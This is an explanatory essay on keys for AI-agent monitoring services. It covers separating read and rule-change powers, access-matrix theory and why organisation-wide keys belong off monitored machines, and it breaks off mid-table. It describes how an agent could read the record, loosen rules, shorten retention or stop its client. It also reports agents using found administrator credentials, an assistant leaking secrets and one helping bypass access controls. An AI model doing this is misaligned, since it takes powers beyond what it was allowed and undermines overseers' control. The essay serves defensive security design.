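# Organisation-wide keys and scoped agent keys: who may read the record of AI agents and who may change the rules

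## Keys, monitored machines and the rules that govern AI agents

An organisation-wide key is a secret string that lets anyone who holds it read what every AI agent in a company has done and change the rules the company applies to those agents. Companies increasingly record their agents' actions on a central server, and the recording software on each machine needs a key to connect to that server. Giving every machine the same organisation-wide key is the simplest arrangement, but it is risky because each monitored agent then runs on a machine that holds a key to the whole record and to the rules.

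### What an agent does on a machine

An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses the next step and ordinary software carries it out. *The Attack and Defense Landscape of Agentic AI* (Kim, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the security of such systems, divides an agent's tools into two groups. Retrieval tools collect information, for example by searching or reading a file. Execution tools change something, for example by writing a file, sending an email or running a command. When a user asks an agent to update a file, the model works out the steps, calls one tool to read the file, composes the new text and calls another tool to save it. Developers of conventional software mostly fix its workflow in advance, but an agent can choose its workflow as it goes, based on the task and what it reads along the way. A company therefore needs a record of what its agent did, because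 the program's code won't show it.

Coding agents, which write and test software, matter most here. They work in a programmer's editor and file system, sometimes with the programmer at the keyboard and sometimes unattended in a container, a sealed-off software environment that behaves much like a separate computer. Besides programming, the talk abstract *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) lists information retrieval, workflow automation and cybersecurity operations as jobs for agents.

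Most of these jobs involve other services. An agent that fixes a bug may have to fetch code from a repository, query a test database and call the company that hosts its language model. Each of these services requires a credential, such as a password or a key, to prove that the caller is allowed to make the request. The monitoring software that runs beside the agent needs a credential too. Apollo Research's *Containers*, a page of the manual for the monitoring product Watcher, distinguishes the coding agent's own credentials from the one that Watcher's client uses to report to the server. The organisation-wide key is for this reporting, and the agent can do its programming without it.

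### Bearer keys

Many services accept a bearer key, a secret string that gives its permissions to whoever presents it. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Jones and Hardt, 2012), an internet standard for such strings, calls them "tokens" and defines them as strings that any holder can use in exactly the same ways as any other holder. A program sends the string with its request. The server first checks that the string is valid and has not expired or been revoked, then checks that it carries enough permission for the request. If either check fails, the server refuses the request. Otherwise it does what the program asked.

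The server cannot tell from that exchange who sent the string, so a copy works as well as the original. Other schemes make the caller prove, with each request, that it also holds a separate cryptographic key. Bearer keys skip that step, which makes them easy to install but also easy to misuse. Jones and Hardt therefore tell developers to protect bearer tokens from disclosure in storage and in transit, and they discourage putting a token in a web address because the address is quite likely to be logged.

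How much a stray copy of a key matters depends on what the key allows. A key's permissions are the kinds of operation it allows, such as writing events or editing rules. Its reach is the set of machines, agents or records those permissions apply to, and its lifetime is how long it works. Centreon's *Managing access tokens*, part of the manual for a monitoring product, describes some tokens for which customers set all three separately. A role fixes the permissions, a scope limits the reach to either the organisation or a single site, and a validity period sets the lifetime.

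The term "organisation-wide" describes a key's reach, not its permissions. Datadog's *API and Application Keys* describes two kinds of key for the company's service, which monitors ordinary computer systems. The first belongs to the customer organisation, and the client on a machine needs it to submit measurements and events. Users who want access to Datadog's programmatic interface need the second as well as the first, and by default the second has the permissions of the person who created it. The first kind serves the whole organisation, but machines use it mainly to send data in.

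Skyvern sells an agent that operates web browsers. According to its *Authentication and permissions*, any key can call every documented function available to its organisation, including those that read and write stored credentials. The key works until someone revokes it, and Skyvern offers no read-only version. By comparison, the sample token in Jones and Hardt's standard expires after 3,600 seconds.

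### How a company monitors its agents

A monitoring system has two main parts. The monitoring client is a program that runs on the same machine as the agent, and a computer or container with the client on it is called a monitored machine. The monitoring service is the central server that stores what agents do and holds the rules. Monitoring happens in four steps.

According to Apollo Research's *Client*, Watcher's client attaches to coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex through hooks. These are points at which the agent's software calls an outside program before continuing, so the client can examine a command before the agent runs it.

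It then reports the action to the service as an event, which is a record of one agent action, such as running a command or changing a file. Watcher's client uploads the conversation, labelled with the machine's name, after tool calls and at the end of each of the agent's turns. Superagent's *Runtime Guardrails*, the manual for a competing product, describes a client that sends less. The full stream of events stays on the machine, and by default the client uploads only the events that matched a rule, the actions it blocked and reports on its own health.

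In the third step the system applies the rules, which are settings that decide what it records, flags, blocks, keeps or sends to a person for approval. One of Superagent's sample rules matches whenever an agent reads a file named ".env", where programmers often keep passwords. By default a match only produces a finding for people to review, but if the company switches the rule to enforcing mode, the client also refuses the action. Watcher adds a language model that scores proposed actions from 1 to 10. The company sets the score at which a person must approve an action and a higher one at which Watcher denies it. Limits on how long the service stores data are also rules. Watcher keeps session content indefinitely unless the customer sets a period of 7 to 365 days, according to Apollo Research's *Organization settings*.

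Some of this work happens on the machine and some on the server, and the split varies between products. The location of the master copy matters more here. If a company distributes its settings through Watcher, each running client fetches the saved version from the service every few minutes, so one edit on the server soon changes how the system treats agents across the company.

People come in at the fourth step, where they review the record, investigate what the system has flagged, and edit rules that prove too strict or too lax. Apollo Research's *Technical Details for Teams* assigns this work to security and engineering leads, who see activity across the organisation, and to security teams, who define the guardrails for everyone. The people in this step need both broad access to the record and the power to change the rules.

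The client has to identify itself to the service, so every monitored machine ordinarily holds a credential that the service accepts. Superagent's client keeps its credential in a configuration file that only the machine's user account can open. The client described in Grafana Labs' *Instrument coding agents* also keeps an access token in a file on the machine. Watcher's client usually relies on a person's sign-in, but the company can give it an organisation key when it runs in a container that nobody is signed in to.

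### A company with 200 monitored machines

Suppose a company has 200 monitored machines with one coding agent on each, and its monitoring service holds 30 rules. Some flag access to password files, some block particular commands, some send an action to a person, and one decides how long the service keeps events. An engineer had to connect a client on each machine to the service. She created one organisation-wide key, put it in the installation script and ran the script on every machine, so that she didn't have to create and keep track of 200 keys. The setup worked the first time, and nobody has had a reason to check it since.

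The key has four permissions:

- write events to the service
- read all events, from every machine
- read the rules
- edit the rules

There are now 200 copies of this key. Anyone who obtains one can read the events of the other 199 machines and edit any of the 30 rules for all 200 agents. Because the copies are identical, the service cannot tell from the key which machine sent a request. Apollo Research describes a mild form of this problem in Watcher, where sessions recorded under an organisation's key belong to the organisation and show no user. It advises customers who need to tell groups of machines apart to issue a key for each group or purpose.

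Engineers do install software this way. One administrator planned to embed a single shared key in the installer for Automox, a tool for managing a company's computers, and asked on the vendor's forum whether stray copies of the installer would be a security risk (*Is distributing my agent access key as part of an installer*). Automox's "agent" is its client program and involves no AI. As far as the administrator could tell, the key could only add a machine to the company's account, which is far less than the key in the example can do, but there seemed to be no way to expire or replace it.

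The example of a key with these four permissions simplifies real monitoring products only a little. Superagent's *Settings* describes an organisation key that gives access to everything in the organisation, including the permanent deletion of findings. That key cannot read the full event stream, however, because in Superagent's design the stream never leaves the machine. Apollo Research's *API* describes the interface through which programs use Watcher. A program can use it to query recorded sessions and to update the organisation's settings. Administrators choose the permissions of each key, so a key would have both powers only if somebody chose to grant them.

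The worry behind it is older than AI. Companies have long kept system administrators from editing the logs of their own actions, because a log is poor evidence about a person who can rewrite it. Watcher applies a similar precaution to the rules by letting a company that hosts the service itself lock the settings so that no single administrator can change them. In the example, the same worry applies to 200 programs.

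Standards for agents' credentials are still at an early stage. Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) published *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, a draft concept paper for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in February. It asks how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that enter their systems and act with little human supervision (Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*). Galluzzo, a co-author, counts more than 600 formal responses. NIST has published a summary of them and is still inviting comments.

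Some vendors have set their own rules without waiting for a standard. Superagent's *Agents* contains this instruction for customers: "Do not place an organization API key on a monitored endpoint." Each machine gets a separate credential, which the company can revoke without affecting the others. *Agents* gives no reason for the instruction, and a company with 200 working installations would reasonably want one before replacing them. It would need to know what someone could do with each of the key's two powers, reading every event and changing the rules, and what they could do with both. It would also need to know why a key with those powers should not be on machines whose agents it helps to monitor, and what the clients on those machines should use instead to connect to the service.

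## Observing and changing as separate powers

The organisation-wide key on the 200 machines lets its holder read what every agent has done and edit the rules for all of them. Computer scientists have distinguished between these two powers since the 1970s, and several vendors now issue keys that grant one without the other. Whether the powers stay separate depends on both the key's listed permissions and what its holder can do indirectly.

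### Access modes

David Elliott Bell and Leonard LaPadula worked at MITRE, an American research organisation, on the security of computers that hold documents at several levels of secrecy. Bell and LaPadula (1973), in *Secure Computer Systems*, gave a general mathematical description of such a computer but did not yet distinguish one way of using a document from another. Their later reports did. An access can observe an object, which takes information out of it, or alter the object, which puts information in. That gives four modes:

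- execute, which neither observes nor alters
- read, which only observes
- append, which only alters
- write, which does both

Append is probably the least familiar mode. It works like a suggestion box, where anyone can put in a note but only the person who opens the box can read them. A monitoring client mostly needs append access to the event record, because its job is to deliver events.

Real keys fit all four modes if the object is the stored events. A Datadog API key, which machines use to send data, appends events. A Watcher key limited to reading session content observes them, and the organisation-wide key does both. The nearest example of a key that does neither is in *Permissions*, a reference page for Honeycomb, a software monitoring service. Any valid Honeycomb key can call the authentication check, but the other functions each require a specific permission, so a key with no permissions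 can do little more than confirm that it is valid.

A key can have one mode for events and another for rules, so calling a key "read-only" means little without specifying events, rules or both. Here, the power to observe means being able to read events from machines other than the holder's own, and the power to change means being able to alter the rules. A client that only delivers its own machine's events and fetches the current rules has neither power.

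Bell and LaPadula's "alter" is too coarse for a record of events because it covers both adding to an object and overwriting it, and a new entry leaves the old ones in place. The key in the example can add events, and none of its four permissions lets it edit or delete them directly. But one of the 30 rules it can edit sets how long the service keeps them.

### An access matrix for the 200 machines

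An access matrix shows who can do what to which object. In *Protection in Operating Systems*, Harrison, Ruzzo and Ullman (1976) give it a row for every subject, meaning anything that can act, and a column for every object. Each cell holds that subject's rights to that object.

Six permissions are enough to describe the example: write own events, read own events, read all events, read rules, change rules and issue keys. The matrix below shows which of these machine 17 has, first with the organisation-wide key and then with an agent key. The last three rows are for people.

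| Holder | Events of machine 17 | Events of the other 199 machines | Rules | Keys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine 17 with the organisation-wide key | write, read | write, read | read, change | none |
| Machine 17 with an agent key | write, read | none | read | none |
| Reviewer | read | read | read | none |
| Rule editor | none | none | read, change | none |
| Key administrator | none | none | none | issue |

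The entry in the first row's second column is "write" because the clients hold identical copies of the key, so any client that can write its own events can in practice write any other client's. The engineer meant each client to report only on its own machine.

The matrix has 200 rows for machines and 200 columns for their events. With the shared key, all 40,000 of those cells contain "read". With agent keys, only 200 do, one for each machine's own events, and the number could be zero if the clients never need to read anything back. An agent that reads its own events learns mostly what it has already done, but if the service stores its scores beside the events, the agent may also see how the monitor judged it. The shared key also adds "change" to 200 cells in the rules column, while the agent keys add it to none.

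### How products divide the powers

Watcher's permissions nearly match this matrix. The sessions:ingest permission lets a key add sessions to the record. Apollo Research describes several levels of read access. One permission gives access to findings, which include scores and explanations of decisions. Another gives access to session content, and a third only to the arguments and results of individual actions that Watcher flagged. Findings can contain transcript excerpts, so access to findings can include some session content.

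Apollo Research distinguishes three permissions for the rules. A client with org:managed-settings:read can fetch the finished settings that it must apply. A person with org:settings:read can also see the document as the administrators wrote it, and saving a new version requires org:settings:write. The org-viewer role, one of Watcher's defaults, lets people observe agents without being able to change the rules. Its holders can read findings from every session in the organisation but have no access to the organisation's settings.

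The write permission is much coarser. It covers the score at which Watcher flags a session, the alerts sent to a Slack channel, the retention period and whether Watcher blocks any actions. A company that wants an engineer to tune one threshold must also let her change the rest.

SonicWall's *Manage API Keys* covers keys for a service that controls access to a company's internal systems. Administrators give each key a level, such as EventWriter, PolicyAuthor, ServiceAuthor, ReadOnly or Admin. Submitting events, managing roles and policies, and managing the organisation's settings are separate permissions, while a single permission covers viewing services, policies, events and the directory. SonicWall therefore divides the power to change things more finely than the power to observe them, the reverse of Watcher.

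Honeycomb has separate permissions for sending events, running queries and managing triggers, which are its alerts. The separation has two gaps. First, to fetch query data, a key needs permission to manage queries and columns as well as to run queries, so a program that only needs to read must also be able to make changes. Second, customers can divide their data into environments, such as testing and production, but the list of people who receive alerts belongs to the whole team, so a key that can edit the list in one environment can edit it for all of them.

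Datadog achieves much of the separation by using API keys to submit data and separate application keys to give access to its wider interface. An application key has all of its creator's permissions by default, but customers can restrict it to chosen ones, and Datadog recommends doing so. An organisation can have 50 API keys by default, so the company with 200 machines would have to ask Datadog's support staff for more to give each machine its own key.

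Mistral, which develops language models, separates ordinary use from administration but separates little else. According to its *Admin API overview*, a standard key never grants administrative access. The Admin API key lets its holder manage users, keys and spending limits, and also retrieve the audit logs. The holder can therefore change what people in the organisation may do and read the log that records such changes.

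LimaCharlie, a security platform, names each permission after an area and an action. Its *Reference* (2025) lists org.conf.get for viewing an organisation's configuration and org.conf.set for modifying it, which clearly separates observing from changing.

Molecule AI, whose platform runs groups of AI agents, takes the opposite approach. Its *Organization API Keys Architecture* (2026) describes keys that all carry full administrative power over the customer's organisation. Each key can create and revoke others, and none expires. The company wanted customers to be able to give an agent a key without worrying about operations, though its list of threats includes a key leaking to a misbehaving AI. The company acknowledges that the damage within the customer's organisation would be large, but accepts this as a trade-off for a test release. It already offers narrower tokens for a single workspace,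 and its *Org-Scoped API Keys* announces limited roles, so that a customer could eventually give a monitoring script only the permissions it needs.

These are vendors' descriptions of their own products, and we have not tested whether the servers enforce everything they describe. They do show that the power to observe can be separated in practice from the power to change. A company that puts a key with both powers on its machines could often have used a narrower one.

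### Cases that are hard to classify

A retention period is a rule, but changing it can destroy part of the record. Suppose a company that uses Watcher has kept everything for a year, and someone sets the period to 7 days, the shortest Watcher allows. The service then removes the content of every session that has been inactive for more than a week. According to Apollo Research, switching the policy off again does not restore any of that content. The 7-day minimum protects recent sessions from this setting.

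So retention belongs in both the rules column and the events columns. Humio, a product for storing logs, handles this by giving retention its own permission. Humio's *Permissions Requirements* separates changing the retention period from deleting a store of logs and from adding data to one, and the permission to create a store does not include changing its retention settings. With a division like that, permission to tune the rules about blocked commands does not also let a person shorten how long the company keeps its records.

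A key that can only read the rules is easier to classify, because it covers one object and allows no changes. It is not quite harmless, since anyone who holds it can learn what the company watches for and the score at which it blocks an action. Withholding the permission from the client gains little, because the client needs the rules to apply them. Apollo Research also has the client keep them in a file on the machine, where an agent running under the same user account could probably read them. It matters more that Watcher's clients can get the finished settings without the broader permission to read the administrators' own document.

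The key that Watcher needs in a container is the most awkward of the three. Apollo Research requires sessions:write:any for full operation, plus org:managed-settings:read if the container is to follow the company's central settings. This key cannot read other people's sessions or change a rule, so it has neither of the two powers, yet it can write to any session in the organisation. It needs that permission because the client records decisions about what the agent may do, and the server accepts them only from a key with authority over the session.

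The narrower sessions:ingest avoids this. Sessions that arrive under it stay separate from a developer's own recordings, even when the two carry the same identifier. But it is enough only for a client that records without enforcing anything, so a company that wants Watcher to block actions in a container has to accept the wider reach. That reach puts the reliability of the record at risk, because someone with a copy of the key could add material to sessions from other machines, and a reviewer would have to consider that possibility before relying on those sessions. This is a smaller risk than losing control of the rules, but it shows why permissions and reach need separate checks.

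### Effective authority

A key's listed permissions can understate what its holder can do. In Honeycomb, a management key with only the api-keys:write scope cannot read events, but its holder can use it to create a configuration key that can query them. The relevant measure here is the holder's effective authority, meaning everything they can do, including by issuing new keys or editing permissions.

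Vendors restrict who can create keys and what permissions those keys can carry. StepSecurity, which protects software build systems, lets a key's creator grant it only permissions the creator already has. LangWatch limits a personal key to its owner's access. A LangWatch service key has no owner whose access could limit it, so only the organisation's administrators may create one. According to Apollo Research, Watcher's programmatic interface doesn't include key management, which the company's sign-in provider handles. A Watcher key therefore cannot be used to issue another through that interface.

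Watcher has an optional restriction that stops administrators and API keys from reading the full content of other people's sessions. Apollo Research notes that while it is on, a person needs an approved request to see a session, and API keys cannot hold such approvals. But anyone with org:settings:write can turn the restriction off, so someone whose key can both read content and write settings can remove it and read the sessions. Users who review access requests can also approve their own, which in effect gives them permission to read.

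Some permissions let the holder act in another person's name. The commercial coding agent Devin, for example, has one that allows an automated account to create sessions on behalf of other users. Any assessment of that account's authority has to include this power.

Permission to read the record can also give someone the power to act in other systems. According to Apollo Research's *Security*, transcripts can contain any secrets the agent encountered, which may include passwords and keys to other services. Watcher replaces the credentials it recognises when it sends an alert to Slack, but the stored transcripts keep the original text. Permission lists don't show this extra access, because it depends on what the agents happened to read.

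### What can be worked out in advance

An administrator who issues a key would like to know beforehand whether its holder could ever obtain a further right, such as the right to change the rules. Harrison and colleagues turned this into a mathematical question. Their model has a fixed list of rights and a fixed list of commands. Each command checks that certain rights are present in the matrix and then performs a series of basic operations. The six basic operations are entering or deleting a right, creating or destroying a subject, and creating or destroying an object.

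A command "leaks" a right if it enters the right into a cell that did not contain it. A starting matrix is safe for that right if no sequence of commands, however long, leads to a leak. Such leaks are often proper, since any useful system lets people grant access. The authors therefore recommend removing trusted subjects from the matrix before checking whether it is safe. In the example, the company would remove its key administrator and rule editors and check what the agent on machine 17 could obtain without them.

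Harrison and colleagues proved that no algorithm can answer the safety question correctly for every system and every starting matrix. Their proof builds a protection system that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, which reads and writes symbols on a tape. Each cell of the tape becomes a subject, and ownership links each subject to the next. The symbol in each cell becomes a right that its subject holds over itself, and each move of the machine becomes a command. The right that stands for the machine's final state appears in the matrix exactly when the machine reaches that state. Mathematicians already knew that no algorithm can predict, for every Turing machine, whether it will reach its final state, so no algorithm can decide safety for every protection system.

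The result is easy to overstate. It rules out a universal checker, but it doesn't stop anyone from establishing that a particular system is safe. The paper itself gives two restricted cases in which an algorithm exists:

- If every command performs only one basic operation, safety is decidable. Tripunitara and Li, in *The Foundational work of Harrison-Ruzzo-Ullman Revisited*, found a mistake in part of the argument for this case, which wrongly assumed that deletions never matter, and supplied a corrected proof.
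- If no command can create subjects or objects, safety is also decidable, though the computation may be impractically long for a large matrix.

Neither case quite describes a monitoring service that issues keys, because issuing a key creates it and gives it rights in the same step. *Foundational Results*, a chapter of the textbook *Computer Security: Art and Science*, reports that Jones, Lipton and Snyder described another tractable system in the same year, one whose safety an algorithm can decide in time proportional to the system's size.

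With six permissions and simple rules for passing them on, a person can do the calculation by hand. Suppose a client's key can write its own machine's events and issue keys, and the service lets an issuer give a new key any permission. Like Watcher, the service also stops keys from reading other machines' events until someone who can change the rules switches that restriction off.

| Step | Permissions the holder now has | Restriction | Can read all events? | Can change rules? |
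|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | write own events, issue keys | on | no | no |
| Issue a key with two more permissions | the same, plus read all events and change rules | on | no | yes |
| Change the restriction | no new permissions | off | yes | yes |

A key that appeared to have neither power has given its holder both in two steps. If the service instead follows StepSecurity's principle, the first step fails because the holder lacks both permissions it would need to grant, so the holder still has neither power.

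Tripunitara and Li give a small example of the same effect. A user called alice owns a file, and the system has a command that lets an owner grant others the right to read, but only if the owner already has that right. Nobody has it at the start, so this one condition ensures that nobody can ever acquire it, however many files and users the system creates.

Calculations like these always end if permissions only accumulate, because every useful step adds at least one of six permissions or lifts the restriction, so there can be at most seven. They become harder as a vendor adds exceptions, temporary approvals and roles that inherit from other roles, which is a practical reason to prefer a simple scheme. They also leave out any passwords in the transcripts.

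### Both powers in one key

Someone who obtains a key that can only observe can seriously breach confidentiality, because the events may include source code, customer data and credentials. But unless one of those credentials gives further access, the monitoring keeps working. The rules still apply to every agent, and reviewers still see what they would have seen.

Someone whose key can only change the rules can weaken the monitoring directly by loosening a rule, but cannot see which agents that rule has been stopping, what reviewers have flagged or whether anyone has reacted to the edit. The change may also leave evidence. Watcher keeps every saved version of the settings document for its clients, so an administrator who compares versions can find the edit and reverse it.

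A holder of both powers can read the record to decide which rule to change, then read it again to check whether the change worked. If the product restricts access to content in the record, the holder can also change that restriction and read more. This argument is based on what the permissions allow, and none of the vendors' documents measures how much worse the combination is. It applies equally to a thief, a dishonest employee and an AI agent.

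Bell and LaPadula saw a danger in combining the powers to observe and alter, even when the holder means no harm. Lecture slides from Portland State University (2008) quote a rule from their 1976 report: if a subject can observe one object and alter another at the same time, the object it alters must be at least as secret as the one it observes. Otherwise information can pass from the more secret object to the less secret one, even though each access would have been acceptable on its own.

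A monitoring service also has objects with different levels of protection. Only a few people might have permission to read full transcripts in Watcher, while a Slack channel that receives its alerts might have many members. Apollo Research warns that fully detailed alerts can show session content to channel members who don't have permission to read it in Watcher. The organisation chooses how much detail alerts include, so an administrator could accidentally expose this content by choosing the wrong setting.

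Splitting the two powers between two keys removes these risks only if different parties hold the keys, an arrangement called separation of duties. If both keys are on machine 17, anyone who can read the files there still has both powers.

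## Why the organisation-wide key should stay off monitored machines

A company that wants to keep the two powers apart has to decide which keys may be on machine 17 at all. The argument for keeping the organisation-wide key off it has three premises:

- If the agent's user account can read a secret, the secret is within the agent's reach.
- A party under oversight should not control the record of its own actions or the rules that apply to them.
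- One machine should not carry authority over the other 199, or be able to read what their events reveal.

The premise about user accounts is a factual claim, and the other two are principles about who should hold power. Anyone who accepts the factual claim and either principle has a reason to move the key. The factual claim needs the closest look, because a key the agent cannot reach gives the agent no power.

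### What the agent's account can read

Operating systems decide who may open a file mainly by user account. A program normally runs under the account of the person who started it and can open any file that person can. The file permissions on the Superagent client's credential therefore keep out other accounts on the machine, but not an agent running under the same account.

*Concepts for Securing Agentic AI Coding and the Terok Environment* (2026) makes the same point about personal laptops, where a coding agent has all of the user's access permissions and could find and use their login credentials. The agent's software also needs a key to call the company that hosts its language model. According to the paper, developers have to hide this key even from that software, because the agent might send the key to a stranger.

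According to Apollo Research's *Hardening dev containers*, the client and the coding agent run as the same user in Watcher's standard example for development containers, and a program in the workspace can read the client's credentials. Apollo Research intends the example for trusted workspaces and tells customers not to rely on it as a security boundary.

Many agents have their own settings that restrict which files they open. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) examined four general-purpose agents (OpenClaw, IronClaw, Nanobot and NemoClaw). All four enforce file access at the same privilege level as they process input, so the part that guards the files is no better protected than the part that reads incoming text. The study did not focus on coding agents, because hosted or managed ones run in more tightly controlled environments. A coding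 agent running in a programmer's own account may not have those controls.

*Agent Authenticator* (2026), which proposes tying agents' credentials to hardware, finds a similar pattern in documented incidents. The agents had broad credentials that happened to be in their environment, and only controls inside the agent protected those credentials. Agents also start other programs, and an agent's own safeguards do not monitor what those programs do.

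TechRadar's *'I leaked secrets'* reports an example found by NordLayer, a security company. A quality assurance engineer asked an AI coding assistant to examine proposed software changes. The project's instructions directed the assistant to a file containing an access token for GitLab, a service that stores code. The file also held production passwords, a token for an internal human resources system and credentials for a business intelligence service. The assistant read the whole file in 10 sessions over three weeks, and each time it sent the contents to an external AI service.

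The assistant then found a fresh copy of the project without that file. It retrieved all the computer's environment variables (named values that the operating system passes to programs), which exposed more passwords. It then wrote, "I leaked secrets into this session's tool output", and advised replacing them.

The task needed only one token, but the assistant got the others too because somebody had stored them all in the same file. If the organisation-wide key had been in that file, the external service would have received it 10 times.

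TechRadar's *'What companies are facing today is an AI zoo'* explains that NordLayer found the incident with AI Scout, a monitoring product it sells, so NordLayer has a commercial interest in such stories. One case doesn't show how common these incidents are, but it does show that an agent can read secrets it doesn't need while doing ordinary work.

### Finding a key and using it

An agent can read a key without using it. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), an audit of agents that overstep their instructions, makes this distinction in its grading guide. Under that guide, an agent has used a credential if it employs somebody else's credential or moves it towards use, even if the action then fails. Discovery alone does not count, nor does using a credential that the user named and told the agent to use.

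*When an AI agent makes a mistake in a database* (2026) measured how often agents came across a more powerful credential and how often they then used it. The experimenters gave agents a database account with limited rights and left an administrator's name and password in one of the tables. In the main set of 4,032 trials with the limited account, agents looked at that table in 384 trials and saw the credential in 106. They used it in 24 of those 106 trials (23%).

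The 24 cases came from two small open models, 20 from Qwen3.5-9B and 4 from Gemma-4-12B, and 18 of them occurred in a single task that the limited account did not have the rights to complete. The rate could be very different for larger models or other tasks. In another task, which the experimenters had designed to test for this behaviour, agents used the credential in none of 288 trials. That is little evidence of restraint, because the credential never appeared in any output and the agents had no chance to use it.

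GitGuardian, a company that sells tools for finding leaked secrets, ran a test with a different outcome. According to Help Net Security's *AI agents now hunt leaked GitHub secrets faster than teams can revoke* (2026), GitGuardian's researchers planted nine credentials in a simulated code repository and gave the repository to an agent built for security testing. In every run in which the agent investigated, it found eight of the nine but declined to use them. It began searching within 6 to 13 seconds, even when prompted only about the repository's general security.

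Agents are good at finding credentials, but their willingness to use them varies with the model and the task. Finding a bearer key is a problem even if the agent never uses it, because anyone with a copy can. If the key appears in the agent's output, it can reach the model's host, the monitoring record or anyone who later reads the session.

### Trusted agents and protected keys

A company might object that its agent is trustworthy, perhaps because it has worked for a year without touching a file it had no reason to open. The tests give this objection some support. GitGuardian's agent declined to use anything, and even the small models left the administrator's credential alone in 82 of the 106 trials that displayed it. Good behaviour does lower the risk, so the objection is partly right.

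It does little about accidents, however. The assistant in NordLayer's main case opened the file because the project's instructions pointed to it. Vakaris Noreika of NordLayer told TechRadar that agents do not retain rules between sessions, so a correction in one session may not prevent the same mistake in the next.

An agent that its user can trust can still act against the company's rules. In a second incident from NordLayer, an assistant helped an employee reach internal documents that the company's approved connection appeared to withhold. The employee may only have wanted convenience, and the assistant did what its user asked. A company that trusted its agents enough to leave them a key that can change the rules would also have little reason to apply rules to them.

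Encrypting the key helps a company whose engineers carry laptops. Kim and colleagues explain that encrypted storage protects credentials at rest, even if somebody takes the storage device. But the service accepts only the original string, so the client has to decrypt the key before sending it. If the client can do this unattended under the agent's account, other programs under that account can usually do it too.

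Putting the key in an environment variable protects it even less. According to Kim and colleagues, many frameworks guide developers to store keys unencrypted in these variables, and in NordLayer's case the assistant read every variable on the computer.

The encryption objection holds when the decrypted key exists only where the agent's account has no access, such as a separate container or a vault. For workspaces that a company does not trust, Apollo Research recommends running the client in its own container, with a key that has only the permissions the client needs, and keeping that key out of the agent's container. A company that does this has taken the key off the monitored machine, as recommended here.

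### Keeping the agent away from the controls

Suppose the agent on machine 17 can reach the organisation-wide key. Whether that matters depends partly on the principle that a party should not control its own oversight. Computer security, commercial record-keeping and government standards all contain versions of this principle.

In the early 1970s, planners working on computers for the US Air Force faced a threat that earlier security had mostly ignored. Many people shared each machine, and one of them, with a legitimate account and permission to run her own programs, might try to take control of the system. Keeping strangers out does not help against someone who is already inside. The planners recommended building systems around a reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt by a program to use data or another program against a list of what that program's user may do. An authority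 outside the program decides what the list allows. The mechanism had to meet three requirements:

- It must be tamper-proof.
- The system must invoke it for every access.
- It must be small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

An AI agent is in much the same position as the planners' malicious user, whatever its intentions, because it has a legitimate account and can write and run programs. Pirch and colleagues make this comparison explicitly when they map operating systems to agents. They put the language model in the place of the user and treat it as untrusted, and they put the surrounding software in the place of the system that mediates the user's actions.

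Monitoring services meet the three requirements only loosely. Watcher uses a language model to score proposed actions, and nobody can analyse such a model completely. A client that runs under the agent's account is also hard to make tamper-proof. The requirements still help identify the problem with the organisation-wide key. Even if the company secured the client and the server perfectly, machine 17 would still hold a key that can change the list both use.

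The planners also treated any program that had to be exempt from the checks as part of the security apparatus, so it too had to be tamper-proof and small enough to analyse. A program that can edit the rules is similar, because it can exempt itself. By that standard, a company that leaves the key on machine 17 should verify the coding agent as thoroughly as the monitor. This is unrealistic for a program built on a language model, especially one that reads text from strangers. Pirch and colleagues found that all four agents in their study put trusted and untrusted data into the same context, the text on which the model bases its next step.

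Military work on computer security dealt mainly with secrecy. In *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies*, Clark and Wilson (1987) argued that the main concern in business data processing is integrity, meaning that nobody changes the data improperly. They based an integrity policy on commercial practice. Under this policy, someone must certify that each procedure for changing important records works correctly, and whoever certifies a procedure may not execute it. Otherwise an employee acting alone could approve a faulty payment procedure and then use the fault to pay herself.

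In the example, a rule editor decides which actions are acceptable and an agent carries actions out. The organisation-wide key allows both jobs to be done from machine 17. The parallel with an employee is imperfect, because an employee can profit from fraud and a coding agent can't. But splitting the jobs also catches honest mistakes, because a second party reviews the procedure before anyone relies on it. If an agent loosened a rule because the rule was blocking its task, no second party would have reviewed the change.

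The same idea appears in NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (2020), a catalogue of security measures. Control AC-5, on separation of duties, requires an organisation to identify which duties should be split between people and to set up access accordingly. It is meant to make it harder for anyone to abuse authorised powers without an accomplice. In one of NIST's examples, the staff who administer access control do not also administer the audit.

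The discussion of AC-5 also warns that violations can span several systems, so an organisation has to consider them together. With the shared key, for example, an inspector who checked only machine 17 would see an ordinary developer's computer, and one who checked only the monitoring service would see a valid key with valid permissions. Neither would find the conflict without checking where the key is stored.

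CSF Tools' *AU-9(4): Access by Subset of Privileged Users* reproduces a more specific control from the catalogue, which allows only a chosen subset of privileged users to manage audit logging. NIST's reason is that people who both have privileged access to a system and are the subject of its audit may make the audit information unreliable by inhibiting the audit or modifying its records. A monitored agent is always the subject of an audit, and the organisation-wide key also gives it privileged access. The company can remove that access and still monitor the agent.

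Another control, AU-9(2), requires an organisation to store audit records on a physically different system from the one being audited, according to Open Security Architecture, a website that reproduces the catalogue. A central monitoring service meets this requirement if the client uploads its events. The shared key undoes part of the benefit, because anyone who has it can use machine 17 to shorten the server's retention period.

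AC-5 and AU-9(4) refer to individuals and roles, so applying them to an AI agent is an inference. The inference is fairly safe because AC-6, the catalogue's least-privilege control, explicitly covers processes that act on behalf of users.

Keeping the organisation-wide key off the machine is useful even if the agent is not malicious, because it makes an innocent agent easier to clear. Suppose a customer's data disappears and the record shows that the agent on machine 17 never touched it. That record is weak evidence if the agent had the key and could have changed what the service keeps.

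### Stopping a client and changing a rule

The most serious objection is that the key makes no difference, because whoever controls a machine can stop the monitoring client on it. An agent that could misuse the key could therefore stop its own monitoring without it. Apollo Research confirms that a program in the workspace can stop Watcher in the standard example. The objection is largely right about machine 17's own events. Removing the key does not guarantee that the client keeps running, so a company that wants that guarantee also has to separate the client from the agent.

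The two failures differ in their effects on the rest of the company, however, and in what reviewers can see afterwards.

| | The client on machine 17 stops | Someone edits a central rule with the shared key |
|---|---|---|
| Machines affected | 1 | up to 200 |
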